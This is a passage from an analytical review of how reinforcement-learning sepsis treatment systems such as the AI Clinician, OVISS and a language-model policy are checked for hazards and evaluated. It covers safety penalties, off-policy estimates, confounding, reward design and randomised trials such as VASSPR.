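1. The top claim is that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. They chose "controlled" because nobody could eliminate the risk.
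2. This splits into a claim about vasopressors and a claim about fluids. The fluids claim is undeveloped.
3. The vasopressor claim splits into one about sudden changes of dose and one about all the other hazards. The second is undeveloped.
4. The claim about sudden changes depends on six barriers: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, the choice of patient data, the design of the model, its evaluation, and its interpretability.
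5. The evidence for evaluation is the comparison of 3%, 35% and 8%. The evidence for the design includes the new input and the new penalty.

The developed part covers one of the six vasopressor hazards, a sudden change in dose, and does not cover fluids. The team say they could address the other hazards in a similar way. This is plausible for some of them, such as giving the wrong drug, but not for giving the wrong dose. The team succeeded with sudden changes because a computer can detect them by subtracting one dose from the next, without a specification of the right dose. Detecting a wrong dose would require that specification, so the specification gap remains for that hazard.

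The evidence for interpretability is also weak. The team trained simpler models to imitate the doctors and the retrained policy, then ranked the measurements by importance. SOFA ranked first for both, and blood pressure and white cell count were also important, which makes clinical sense. But these models predicted only whether a patient would get a vasopressor, not how much, so they are of little use in judging sudden changes in dose.

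The team do not report how retraining affected the other five hazards. A policy that rarely raises a dose sharply might respond too slowly when a patient's circulation suddenly fails, so controlling one hazard could make another worse.

### Four dangerous combinations

In 2022, Festor and colleagues applied the same idea to the AI Clinician, but with several hazards instead of one. Festor and Komorowski recall in a blog post for the University of York that Yan Jia had identified a hazard in the original system, which had no hard-coded rules to stop it making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinicians on the team then defined four scenarios in which a patient gets far too little or far too much of one or both treatments.

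The table shows how often each situation arose among 984,269 recorded decisions, and how often doctors then gave the treatment defined as unsafe. Blood pressure is mean arterial pressure, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Treatment defined as unsafe | Times the condition arose | Times doctors gave the treatment |
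|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Top vasopressor dose (above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or below and central venous pressure of 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Blood pressure of 75 or above, central venous pressure of 15 or above, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Top fluid dose (above 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

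The researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for every recorded decision that matched a scenario. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy.

By these definitions, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2% of the total. For the same patients, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe recommendations and the retrained version made 18,929 (1.9%). Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained version made 12% fewer than the doctors. But the original already made fewer than the doctors, and retraining removed only 1,150 of its unsafe recommendations, less than 6%.

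### Penalties and hard limits

A hard limit would have removed all of them. Before making a recommendation, a program would check the patient's measurements against the four scenarios, delete any forbidden treatment, and choose the best of those left. A penalty only makes a treatment less attractive. On the AI Clinician's scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival (ignoring discounting), so the system will still recommend a penalised treatment if it estimates that the improvement in survival is larger than that.

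The AI Clinician's design probably weakened the penalty further. It sorts patients into 750 states and gives everyone in a state the same advice. If the retrained version kept these states, it would have averaged the penalty for a treatment over all the patients in a state who received it. If one in ten of them had a blood pressure below 55, the average penalty would be 3 points, equivalent to only 1.5 percentage points of survival. A hard limit based on each patient's own blood pressure would not have this problem.

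The hazard that Jia identified was the absence of hard-coded rules, and the retraining did not add any.

There is a case for using penalties instead of hard limits. Festor and colleagues point out that no clear threshold separates low blood pressure from normal, and a hard limit at 55 would treat readings of 54 and 56 very differently. Some patients also need a treatment that is dangerous for most others. But a penalty only raises the estimated benefit required to recommend that treatment. It does not identify the patients who need it, and the estimate may be wrong. A hard limit does little harm when the system only gives advice, because the doctor can still order the treatment without a recommendation. The limit would be more serious if the system controlled the pump.

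Hard limits need to be checked against each other. For example, if a patient is on the top vasopressor dose and their blood pressure has risen above 95, Scenario B rules out continuing at that dose, and a hard limit on sudden changes would rule out stopping. These two rules are compatible because intermediate doses are still permitted. As developers add rules, they should have a computer confirm that every patient still has at least one permitted treatment.

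Engineers already use hard limits in the artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) includes requirements to stop the pump once it has delivered a maximum amount and to suspend insulin when measured or predicted glucose falls below a threshold. The controller also has a numerical target, which is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and suspending insulin is the right response when glucose is low. Sepsis has no agreed target of this kind, and stopping treatment can kill a patient in shock, so hard limits on doses leave much more of the treatment decision unspecified.

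### What the safer policy costs

Festor and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to check whether the penalties had made the AI Clinician less effective. The original policy had an estimated value of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors' 0. They conclude that there was no real trade-off between performance and safety.

The figures of 99.5 and 90 can't support this conclusion, because they come from different reward functions. The first is based only on survival and death, while the second also subtracts 30 points for each unsafe decision. The drop of 9.5 points could mean that the retrained policy saved as many lives but made about one penalised decision for every three patients. It could also mean that survival fell by nearly five percentage points and the policy incurred no penalties. The researchers acknowledge that the penalties alone should lower the value. To measure the effect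 on survival, they could score both policies on survival alone and count unsafe decisions separately.

The comparison with doctors has the opposite bias, because the doctors' score does not include penalties and would be lower if it did. But the estimates are hard to believe, because a value of 99.5, taken literally, means that more than 99.7% of patients would survive.

The thesis by Jia gives more comparable figures for the study of sudden dose changes. That study put the penalty for sudden changes in the loss rather than the reward, so the same reward function could score all three policies. The doctors scored 7.16, the original policy 10.9 and the retrained policy 8.07. On these figures, reducing sudden changes removed about three-quarters of the policy's estimated advantage over doctors.

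Some of the lost advantage may never have been real. The scores have no margins of error, and they come from a model of patients built from the same hospital records. Doctors rarely made sudden jumps, so the model had few examples of what happens after one. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that safety penalties have no downside.

### Decisions that were unsafe on purpose

According to the table, doctors left very low blood pressure essentially untreated more than half the time. Either they were often negligent or many of these decisions were not actually unsafe.

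To look for reasons, Festor and colleagues trained models to predict when doctors would make an unsafe decision. In scenario A, such decisions were more common for patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate, so doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the other patients were probably dying. The researchers had tried to exclude anyone whose treatment was limited or withdrawn, but they expect that some remained. In scenario B, some doctors probably raised blood pressure deliberately. After one kind of brain haemorrhage, the arteries in the brain can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to push more blood through them.

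Other decisions look more like mistakes. In scenario B, unsafe decisions were more common for very sick patients, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have left some of them on a high dose after they no longer needed it. In scenario D, unsafe decisions were more common for patients who were producing little urine. Doctors often give fluid to treat low urine output, although it can do harm and may not help the kidneys.

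The total of 21,489 therefore includes both errors and sound decisions, so a policy with a lower total is not necessarily safer. Scenario A, where the label is most doubtful, accounts for about 73% of the total. The researchers did not examine whether patients did worse after decisions labelled unsafe, because such outcomes are hard to estimate from the records.

A policy can also avoid scenario A without treating the patient properly. The retrained AI Clinician recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to correct untreated low blood pressure. But even the smallest dose of vasopressor, or 21 millilitres of fluid an hour, takes a decision out of the scenario. The count of unsafe decisions therefore falls whether or not the treatment is enough to raise the patient's blood pressure.

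### Limits on the average patient

More recent researchers have replaced the trial-and-error penalty with constrained reinforcement learning. The developer defines a safety cost $c$, such as 1 for every time step in which the patient's oxygen is too low, and sets a limit $\bar{c}$ on the total. The system then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \bar{c}$$

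One common way to do this is to subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward and raise $\lambda$ during training while the policy exceeds the limit. The developer no longer has to guess that a penalty should be 30 points, but still has to decide what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable.

The limit applies to the expected total across patients. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a policy is allowed an average of one unsafe four-hour step per patient over 72 hours. It can meet this limit if 17 patients have no unsafe steps and an eighteenth is in danger for all 18 steps.

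In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied constraints of this type to 18,923 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. The constraints covered oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram an hour. They also added a "guardian", which limits how often the policy may reach combinations of patient state and treatment rare in the records. With both safeguards, their model estimated mortality at 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under standard care.

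In the model's predictions, the version with limits on oxygen and urine but no guardian reduced the number of unsafe readings for both measurements. But it almost never agreed with doctors' decisions, and its treatment changed much more abruptly than theirs. Its score for abrupt changes was about 12 times the doctors' for vasopressors and about 76 times for fluids. A safety check limited to those two measurements would have missed these problems. With the guardian added, both scores were almost identical to the doctors'.

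The guardian uses clinician practice as a baseline for every treatment, while R0 uses it only for sudden changes. Both have the same weakness, because a treatment can be common in the records and still be dangerous. In the data used by Festor and colleagues, doctors left very low blood pressure essentially untreated 15,630 times, and a guardian trained on those records might well accept that decision. Yan and colleagues recognise that the records may contain unsafe treatment, which is one reason they also set explicit limits. The guardian would also tend to exclude good treatments that are rare.

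Limits on a patient's measurements raise another problem, because measurements are proxy outcomes. A policy that must keep urine output above a limit may give more fluid when output falls. That could lead to scenario D, in which a patient who already has too much fluid receives a large additional dose. One team's safety limit could therefore encourage a treatment that another team defined as a hazard.

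Researchers have not settled on a common list of limits. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses a lactate limit of 8.5 millimoles per litre, more than four times the level in the definition of septic shock, so it rules out only extreme readings. Its system also penalises using vasopressors, whereas scenario A penalises withholding them. Both penalties are defensible, but a developer who combined them would have to decide how much each should count.

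*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) offers simulated patients on which developers can compare treatment policies. For sepsis, it reports a treatment score based on SOFA and a safety score based on lactate. Separating the two avoids the confusion over the AI Clinician's values of 99.5 and 90, but a policy could score well on lactate and still change doses suddenly or give fluid to a fluid-overloaded patient.

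### Dangers that nobody listed

Festor and colleagues name several hazards that they left out but expect a fully developed system to cover, including giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure, fluid on the lungs or acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. Developers can keep adding hazards to the list, but only after someone has thought of them and found a way to detect them in the record. Moderate errors, such as giving slightly too much fluid to a large group of patients, are the hardest to list, although they could do more total harm than a few extreme doses.

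Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself" and describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is not meant for use as it stands. In the University of York blog post, Festor and Komorowski compare the four scenarios to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. A car that never does this is safer, but it can still crash in other ways.

This is a good defence of the approach. Checking for known dangers takes few resources, puts no patients at risk, and can stop a bad system before a trial begins. It showed that a policy made sudden jumps for 35% of patients, even though the policy's estimated value was well above the doctors'. But a necessary check is useful only if developers act on failures, and the retrained AI Clinician still made 18,929 recommendations for treatments its developers had defined as unsafe. Before a trial, the developers would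 need either to block those recommendations or to have clinicians establish which were justified.

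## How can a recommendation be tested when the right treatment is unknown?

A sepsis system that avoids every listed danger can still give poor advice. To find out whether its advice helps, researchers can use past records to estimate how patients would have done if doctors had followed it, or they can have doctors follow it and observe how patients do. Developers start with records because using them is cheap and puts nobody at risk.

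### Estimating a policy's value from records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of patients whom doctors treated under one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. The basic method gives extra weight to patients who happened to get the treatment the new policy recommends. Suppose 100 patients shared a recorded state, doctors gave dose A to 30 of them and dose B to 70, and 24 of the 30 on A survived. A policy that always chooses A would give it to all 100, so each of the 30 stands in for 1/0.3, or about 3.3, patients. The estimated survival rate under that policy is 80%, and the estimate doesn't use the outcomes of the 70 patients on B.

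Sepsis treatment involves a series of decisions, so researchers multiply the weights. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability that doctors choose action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that the new policy does. If patient $i$ had $T_i$ decisions and a total reward of $G_i$, the importance-sampling estimate of the policy's value is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

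If the policy has one fixed recommendation for each state, $\pi$ is 1 when the doctor's choice matched that recommendation and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore removes the patient from the estimate.

The number of patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout falls quickly with each decision. If doctors took the recommended action 30% of the time at each of 10 independent steps, only about 6 patients in a million ($0.3^{10}$) would match, and each would stand in for about 170,000 patients. At 80% agreement, about 107 in 1,000 would match, with a weight of about 9 each. The AI Clinician makes up to 18 decisions per patient. For even 1% of patients to have followed its advice for all 18, doctors would have had to agree with it about 77% of the time at every step. Real decisions are not independent, because a doctor who agrees with the policy at one step will probably agree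 at the next, so the true numbers may be better than these, but there are still fewer patients to judge a policy by the more it differs from normal practice.

Many researchers use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This usually makes the estimate steadier and keeps it within the range of the recorded rewards, at the price of some bias. It can still go badly wrong. If only three patients followed the policy and all three lived, the estimated survival is 100%. The effective sample size gives some warning:

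$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 500 patients with equal weights it is 500. If one patient has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

### Confounding and the choice of reward

Reweighting corrects only for differences that appear in the record. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but half of them look ashen, which the doctors can see but have not recorded. Suppose also that 90% of the patients who look well will survive and 60% of the ashen ones will, whatever dose they get. Doctors give a low dose to 40 of the 50 who look well and to 10 of the 50 who look ashen. Of the 50 patients on the low dose, 42 survive, so a policy that always gives the low dose has an estimated survival of 84%, when the true figure is 75%. More records from the same doctors would narrow the uncertainty around the estimate but would not correct the error.

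Off-policy evaluation also takes the reward as given. In the earlier example of treatments F and V, a reward of one point for each unit of lactate ranked V higher, although V led to 20 more deaths per 1,000 patients. An evaluation that used the same reward would rank V higher too, even with perfect data. A high estimated value is therefore evidence of benefit only if the reward measures benefit.

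### The AI Clinician's evaluation

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used weighted importance sampling in their 2018 paper on the AI Clinician. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, they concluded that the treatments the system selected were on average better than those of human clinicians. They also reported that in a second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

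Neither result is strong evidence that the system would save lives. In nearly a third of its states, doctors had seldom chosen the recommended pair of doses, so a patient who passed through several of those states had almost no chance of matching the policy throughout. The comparison of matching and non-matching doses has the same weakness as the sedation study, because the patients whose doses matched may have been healthier.

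Russell Jeter and colleagues challenged the paper in 2019, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They looked at the treatments the system suggested for individual patients, which an average score can hide. Komorowski and colleagues published more details of the method that year, partly because their work joined two very different research communities, intensive care and machine learning. Such details can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't replace data on patients who were treated according to the policy. The system was later retrained because it was found to make some obviously dangerous recommendations, which suggests that looking at individual cases was the right idea.

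### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A larger study in 2025 addressed the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Most patients with septic shock who need a vasopressor first get noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage). If that is not enough, doctors may add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels in a different way, but no trial has established the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide this. The study used the records of 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals.

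The policy was trained on 3,608 patients in California and tested mainly on 10,217 patients from three other datasets. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, it recommends whether to start vasopressin. Two options an hour are much easier to evaluate than 25 dose combinations. The table compares the policy's recommendations with what doctors did for those 10,217 patients.

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
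|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock to starting | 5 | 4 |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (millimoles per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The medians describe different groups of patients, because the policy's larger change is in who gets vasopressin. It starts the drug in nearly three times as many people as doctors did, and the additional patients are presumably less ill on average. That would lower the medians even if the policy treated the sickest patients exactly as doctors did.

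Weighted importance sampling estimated a higher total reward for the policy than for the doctors' treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths in hospital. For each hour, they checked whether the doctor's action matched the policy's, and they weighted patients to balance recorded differences between those whose treatment matched and those whose did not. The odds of death were lower when the treatment matched (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

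About 41% of the test patients died. If the association were causal and doctors always followed the policy, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean very roughly five or six fewer deaths per 100 patients, which is a lot for a change in the use of one drug. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, cite an analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. It found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), which would mean about two fewer deaths per 100.

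Those trials tested whether to give the drug at all, and starting it at the right time might work better. VASST, a trial of 778 patients described in *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, provides some support for this. Adding vasopressin made no difference to deaths overall, but in patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those who received it died within 28 days, against 35.7% of those on noradrenaline alone. Kalimouttou and colleagues report only weak evidence that the effect differed with severity (p = 0.10).

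### Were the matching patients simply healthier?

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their result for confounding in several ways. They calculated an E-value, which is the smallest association that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome in order to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, it is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

An odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, so a standard approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio. Inverting 0.81 to put it above 1 gives $R = 1/\sqrt{0.81} \approx 1.11$ and an E-value of 1.46, which matches the published figure. A factor that made both following the policy and survival about 46% more likely could account for all of the apparent benefit. The end of the confidence interval closer to 1, 0.91, gives an E-value of only about 1.27, so a factor of that size would be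 enough to make the result statistically inconclusive.

Such a factor could plausibly be the source of the infection or how quickly doctors removed it, for instance by draining an abscess. The study had no data on either. Murray and colleagues add early and appropriate antibiotics, which can determine whether a patient survives. A team that treats infection quickly may also be quick to add vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves mention that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention to the patient.

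To allow for differences among hospitals and among intensive-care units, the researchers added features of both to the analysis. In the largest dataset, from Pittsburgh, the odds ratio was then 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. They call this consistent with the main result. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

They also looked for associations that should not exist. Following the policy should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered time block, and they found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval from 0.94 to 1.44). This test can catch some errors in the analysis, but it can reveal little about confounding by severity, which matters most here, because sicker patients are more likely to die but no more likely to die in an odd-numbered block. They also tested a hypothetical policy of starting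 vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began, and found no association with death. This second test is more relevant because severity could have distorted its result.

The result also depended on design choices. With two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio for death to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. A real benefit could still depend on choosing good settings, but a doctor has no independent way to know which settings are good.

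A simple rule that did as well as the learned policy would be much easier to check. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose exceeds 0.7, and all three did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin too late to be relevant, and suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold.

The Bottom Line points out that the training method could select actions that no doctor had taken in a given state, without penalty. The appraisal still favours a bedside trial in which a human checks that the decisions are not dangerous. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

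### A reward for what the drug does anyway

The OVISS reward gives points when the noradrenaline dose falls, and vasopressin is known to reduce the noradrenaline a patient needs. Starting vasopressin therefore tends to earn points whether or not it helps the patient survive, and more data would not fix this. In VASST, vasopressin made no difference to deaths overall despite this effect. As a surrogate endpoint, a lower noradrenaline dose does not capture the treatment's whole effect on survival.

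According to The Bottom Line, the policy loses 20 points if the patient dies and gains:

- 1 point for each hour survived
- 1 point if noradrenaline falls over the next four hours
- 1 point if low blood pressure recovers to at least 65 over the next four hours
- 1 point if lactate falls over the next six hours
- 3 points if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours

Vasopressin can raise blood pressure directly, so it can earn that point too. It may also earn the SOFA points by allowing a lower dose of noradrenaline. Under the usual scoring, noradrenaline above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute adds four points to SOFA and a smaller dose adds three, so bringing the dose below 0.1 lowers the score by itself.

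Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards like these can add up to more than the penalty for death. If the policy receives them every hour, as the description suggests, one lasting fall in SOFA could be rewarded six times, because it would lie within the six-hour window of six successive steps. That would earn 18 points, almost enough to cancel the penalty for a death. In another example, from The Bottom Line, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours and one who dies there after 44 hours both score 24 points for survival time and death combined.

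The discount reduces the penalty further. Murray and colleagues say that a factor of 0.99 gives heavy priority to long-term outcomes, but the OVISS policy applies the discount every hour. A death in hour 120 therefore subtracts only about 6 points, instead of 20, from the value calculated at the first decision.

None of this can explain the odds ratio of 0.81, because that analysis counted actual deaths and ignored the points. But the flaw does affect which policy the training produced. A policy that earns points for replacing one drug with another may well recommend vasopressin for 87% of patients when a smaller group would benefit. Giving the components of the reward equal weights removed the statistically significant advantage, which shows that the weights matter. As a more useful check, Murray and colleagues propose retraining the policy with a reward in which death always outweighs everything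 else. If the retrained policy still recommended vasopressin for most patients, and matching it was still associated with fewer deaths, this objection would be much weaker.

### Policies built on language models

A language model that answers in free text is hard to evaluate from records, because importance sampling needs the probability of every possible action. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, built a system that supplies these probabilities. It works in four steps:

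1. A language model trained to imitate doctors reads the patient's measurements as labelled text.
2. It can answer only with one of five vasopressor levels and one of five fluid levels, which gives a probability for each of the 25 combinations.
3. The system draws eight candidates from these probabilities, and a separate numerical model, trained on survival, picks the best.
4. Another language model writes an explanation after the choice is final, so persuasive wording can't influence the treatment.

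The selection step can greatly change how often the system chooses a treatment. If the language model gives a combination probability $p$ and the numerical model ranks it highest, the system chooses it with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, so a probability of 20% rises to 83%. If doctors also chose that combination 20% of the time, a patient who received it gets a weight of about 4.2 for that step, and a patient who received the top-ranked combination at ten such steps in a row gets a weight of about 1.6 million. Pei and colleagues limit the weight at each step to 20, which does not prevent this because 4.2 is already below the limit.

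They therefore used a doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, it is

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat{V}(s_i) + w_i\left(G_i - \hat{Q}(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat{V}(s_i)$ is the outcome the model predicts for patient $i$ under the new policy. The second part is the model's weighted error on the treatment the patient actually got. In a large sample, the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. Unrecorded confounding can make both wrong.

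The table gives the results for 500 patients held back from the training data. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, so a true value must lie between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Outcome model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |
| Language model that only imitates doctors | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
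| Neural network following the AI Clinician's approach | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 |

The full system scored 0.214 higher than the doctors. If we ignore discounting, this difference would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where about 15 in 100 died. Better doses of two familiar treatments seem unlikely to prevent most deaths from sepsis.

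The other rows give more reason for doubt. The estimate for random doses is outside the possible range. The language model that imitates doctors should score about as well as they do, but its doubly robust estimate is negative, which would mean that more than half of its patients died. The network based on the AI Clinician's approach scores better than doctors by one method and worse by the other.

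Pei and colleagues report the cause. For the full system, the effective sample size at the end of treatment was 1.9 out of 500, and the largest weight was two-thirds of the total. They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. The narrow interval around 0.881 is not very reassuring, because the researchers calculated it by resampling the same 500 patients and kept the fitted models fixed.

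The researchers then ran a test with 571 patients from a second hospital, in Beijing. The system there chose only the vasopressor level, and the researchers blended each policy with the doctors' behaviour so that no weight could become too large. The system's advantage over doctors fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. After blending, random doses had the same estimated value as the doctors' doses (0.330), so the policies may have become too similar to tell apart.

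The gain does not appear to come from the language model, because selection produced similar estimates when Pei and colleagues replaced it with a small numerical network trained to imitate doctors. They argue that the language model is valuable because it makes the recommendation readable. One of their illustrations supports this argument. In it, the system recommends continuing a high fluid dose for a patient with stable blood pressure, normal lactate and a lot of accumulated fluid, and an imagined reviewer lowers the dose. The recommendation resembles one of the dangerous combinations that Festor and colleagues defined, and the system's average score would not reveal it.

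### Following the policy in patients

A randomised trial avoids the reweighting problem. Because patients are assigned at random to care with or without the system, the two groups will on average contain the same proportion of ashen patients, even if nobody records how they look. The analysis can therefore count every patient equally. The trial also tests the advice as doctors use it, including when they ignore it.

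Researchers have tested reinforcement learning in patients, but for decisions with less at stake in the next few hours. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the REINFORCE trial, in which a learning system personalised messages encouraging people to take their medicines, and a study of insulin advice that included clinical results. A badly chosen message does far less harm than a badly chosen vasopressor dose, so success with messages is weak evidence for using reinforcement learning in sepsis. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their own policy needs randomised trials before it is used at the bedside.

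The closest large trial to OVISS is the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial, or VASSPR (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*). It compares two fixed thresholds for adding vasopressin: a noradrenaline dose (or its equivalent in other vasopressors) of 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched between the thresholds every month, starting from a random assignment. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

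The trial was due to stop enrolling at the end of July 2025. Biotech Hunter's copy of its registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists an enrolment of 2,050 patients and a main outcome completion date of July 2026. The page of the same title on FDAAA TrialsTracker, which monitors whether American trials report on time, lists 31 July 2027 as the deadline for posting results.

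VASSPR tests the general idea behind OVISS, that doctors should start vasopressin at lower noradrenaline doses. VASSPR's higher threshold is close to the doctors' median dose in OVISS (0.37), and its lower one is below the learned policy's median (0.20). But the learned policy also uses the SOFA score, lactate and the time since shock began. A quarter of its recommendations to start came at noradrenaline doses of 0.08 or less and a quarter at 0.45 or more, so it sometimes recommends starting earlier than VASSPR's early strategy and sometimes later than its late one.

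If patients clearly did better with the lower threshold, that would support starting vasopressin earlier, but a learned policy might not be needed to do so. If the lower threshold increased deaths, a policy that starts vasopressin in 87% of patients would be hard to defend. If there were no clear difference, a learned policy could still help by picking the right patients.

A result of that last kind is quite possible. Peltan and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. They expected only about 70% of patients to reach a dose of 0.1, and the strategies treat the other 30% identically. For overall mortality to fall by 5.4 percentage points, the lower threshold would have to cut mortality by nearly 8 points among the patients it affects, which is more than even the rough figure from OVISS suggests.

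### Equipoise, blinding and new versions

Doctors can ethically assign treatments at random only if it is uncertain which option is better, a condition called equipoise. VASSPR meets this condition easily because both thresholds are within normal practice, and doctors can depart from the assigned one whenever they think a patient needs something else. An ethics board therefore allowed the researchers to enrol patients without individual consent. There would often have been no time to obtain it, because shock needs treatment within minutes.

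A learned policy is harder to fit into this arrangement. The recommendations that differ most from normal practice are the most informative, but an ethics board also has the most reason to question them. Doctors may also be unsure whether the policy is better on average but certain that its advice for a particular patient is wrong.

Letting doctors override the advice deals with the ethical problem but weakens the test. Suppose doctors follow the policy in only 60% of the cases where its recommendation differs from their own choice, and the benefit shrinks in proportion. The trial then needs about 2.8 times as many patients ($1/0.6^2$) to detect it. If doctors mostly reject the dangerous recommendations, the trial will also provide little evidence of how the policy would perform with less careful users.

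Blinding means keeping people unaware of which treatment a patient is getting, so that their expectations do not affect the results. Doctors have to see a system's advice to act on it. Researchers could blind them by showing the control group's doctors other advice, but advice plausible enough to pass for the system's would itself be a treatment. VASSPR does not blind patients or doctors. Its main outcome is death, and most of its data are collected automatically from electronic records, which reduces the risk of bias. Doctors who know that a system is involved may still watch their patients more closely, which could lower deaths even if the advice were worthless.

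Doctors may also start applying what they learn from the policy to patients in the control group. Switching whole hospitals between strategies each month, as VASSPR does, reduces this problem, though doctors can still remember last month's advice. Delivering the advice is fairly easy. A registry copy on Clinical Trials Finder describes a trial at the Cleveland Clinic in which alerts prompt doctors to start vasopressin within one of two ranges of noradrenaline dose. The ranges are fixed, but a hospital could use similar alerts for a learned policy.

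Unlike a drug, software can change during a trial, because developers can retrain it at any time. VASSPR began enrolling in February 2024 and may not post its results until mid-2027, by which time a developer could have produced several new versions. If the developers freeze the policy, the trial gives a clear result for a version that may be out of date. If they update it partway through, the result is an average over versions that might all have been replaced by the time the trial ends.

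Some changes to a program are too small to matter, but a developer can't tell which ones from the size of the change alone. In OVISS, changing either the time step or the reward weights was enough to remove the statistically significant advantage. Before relying on an old trial, a developer should at least run the old and new versions on the same patient records and count how often their recommendations differ. The developer can reasonably apply the old evidence to the new version if the two agree in nearly every case. If they disagree about many of the sickest patients, the old trial provides little evidence about how the new version would treat them.

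### Harms too rare for a trial to find

Suppose 1,000 patients follow a policy and none suffers a particular harm, such as a collapse in blood pressure caused by a bad recommendation. The true rate may still be above zero. If each patient has a probability $p$ of the harm, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 patients is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.3\%$$

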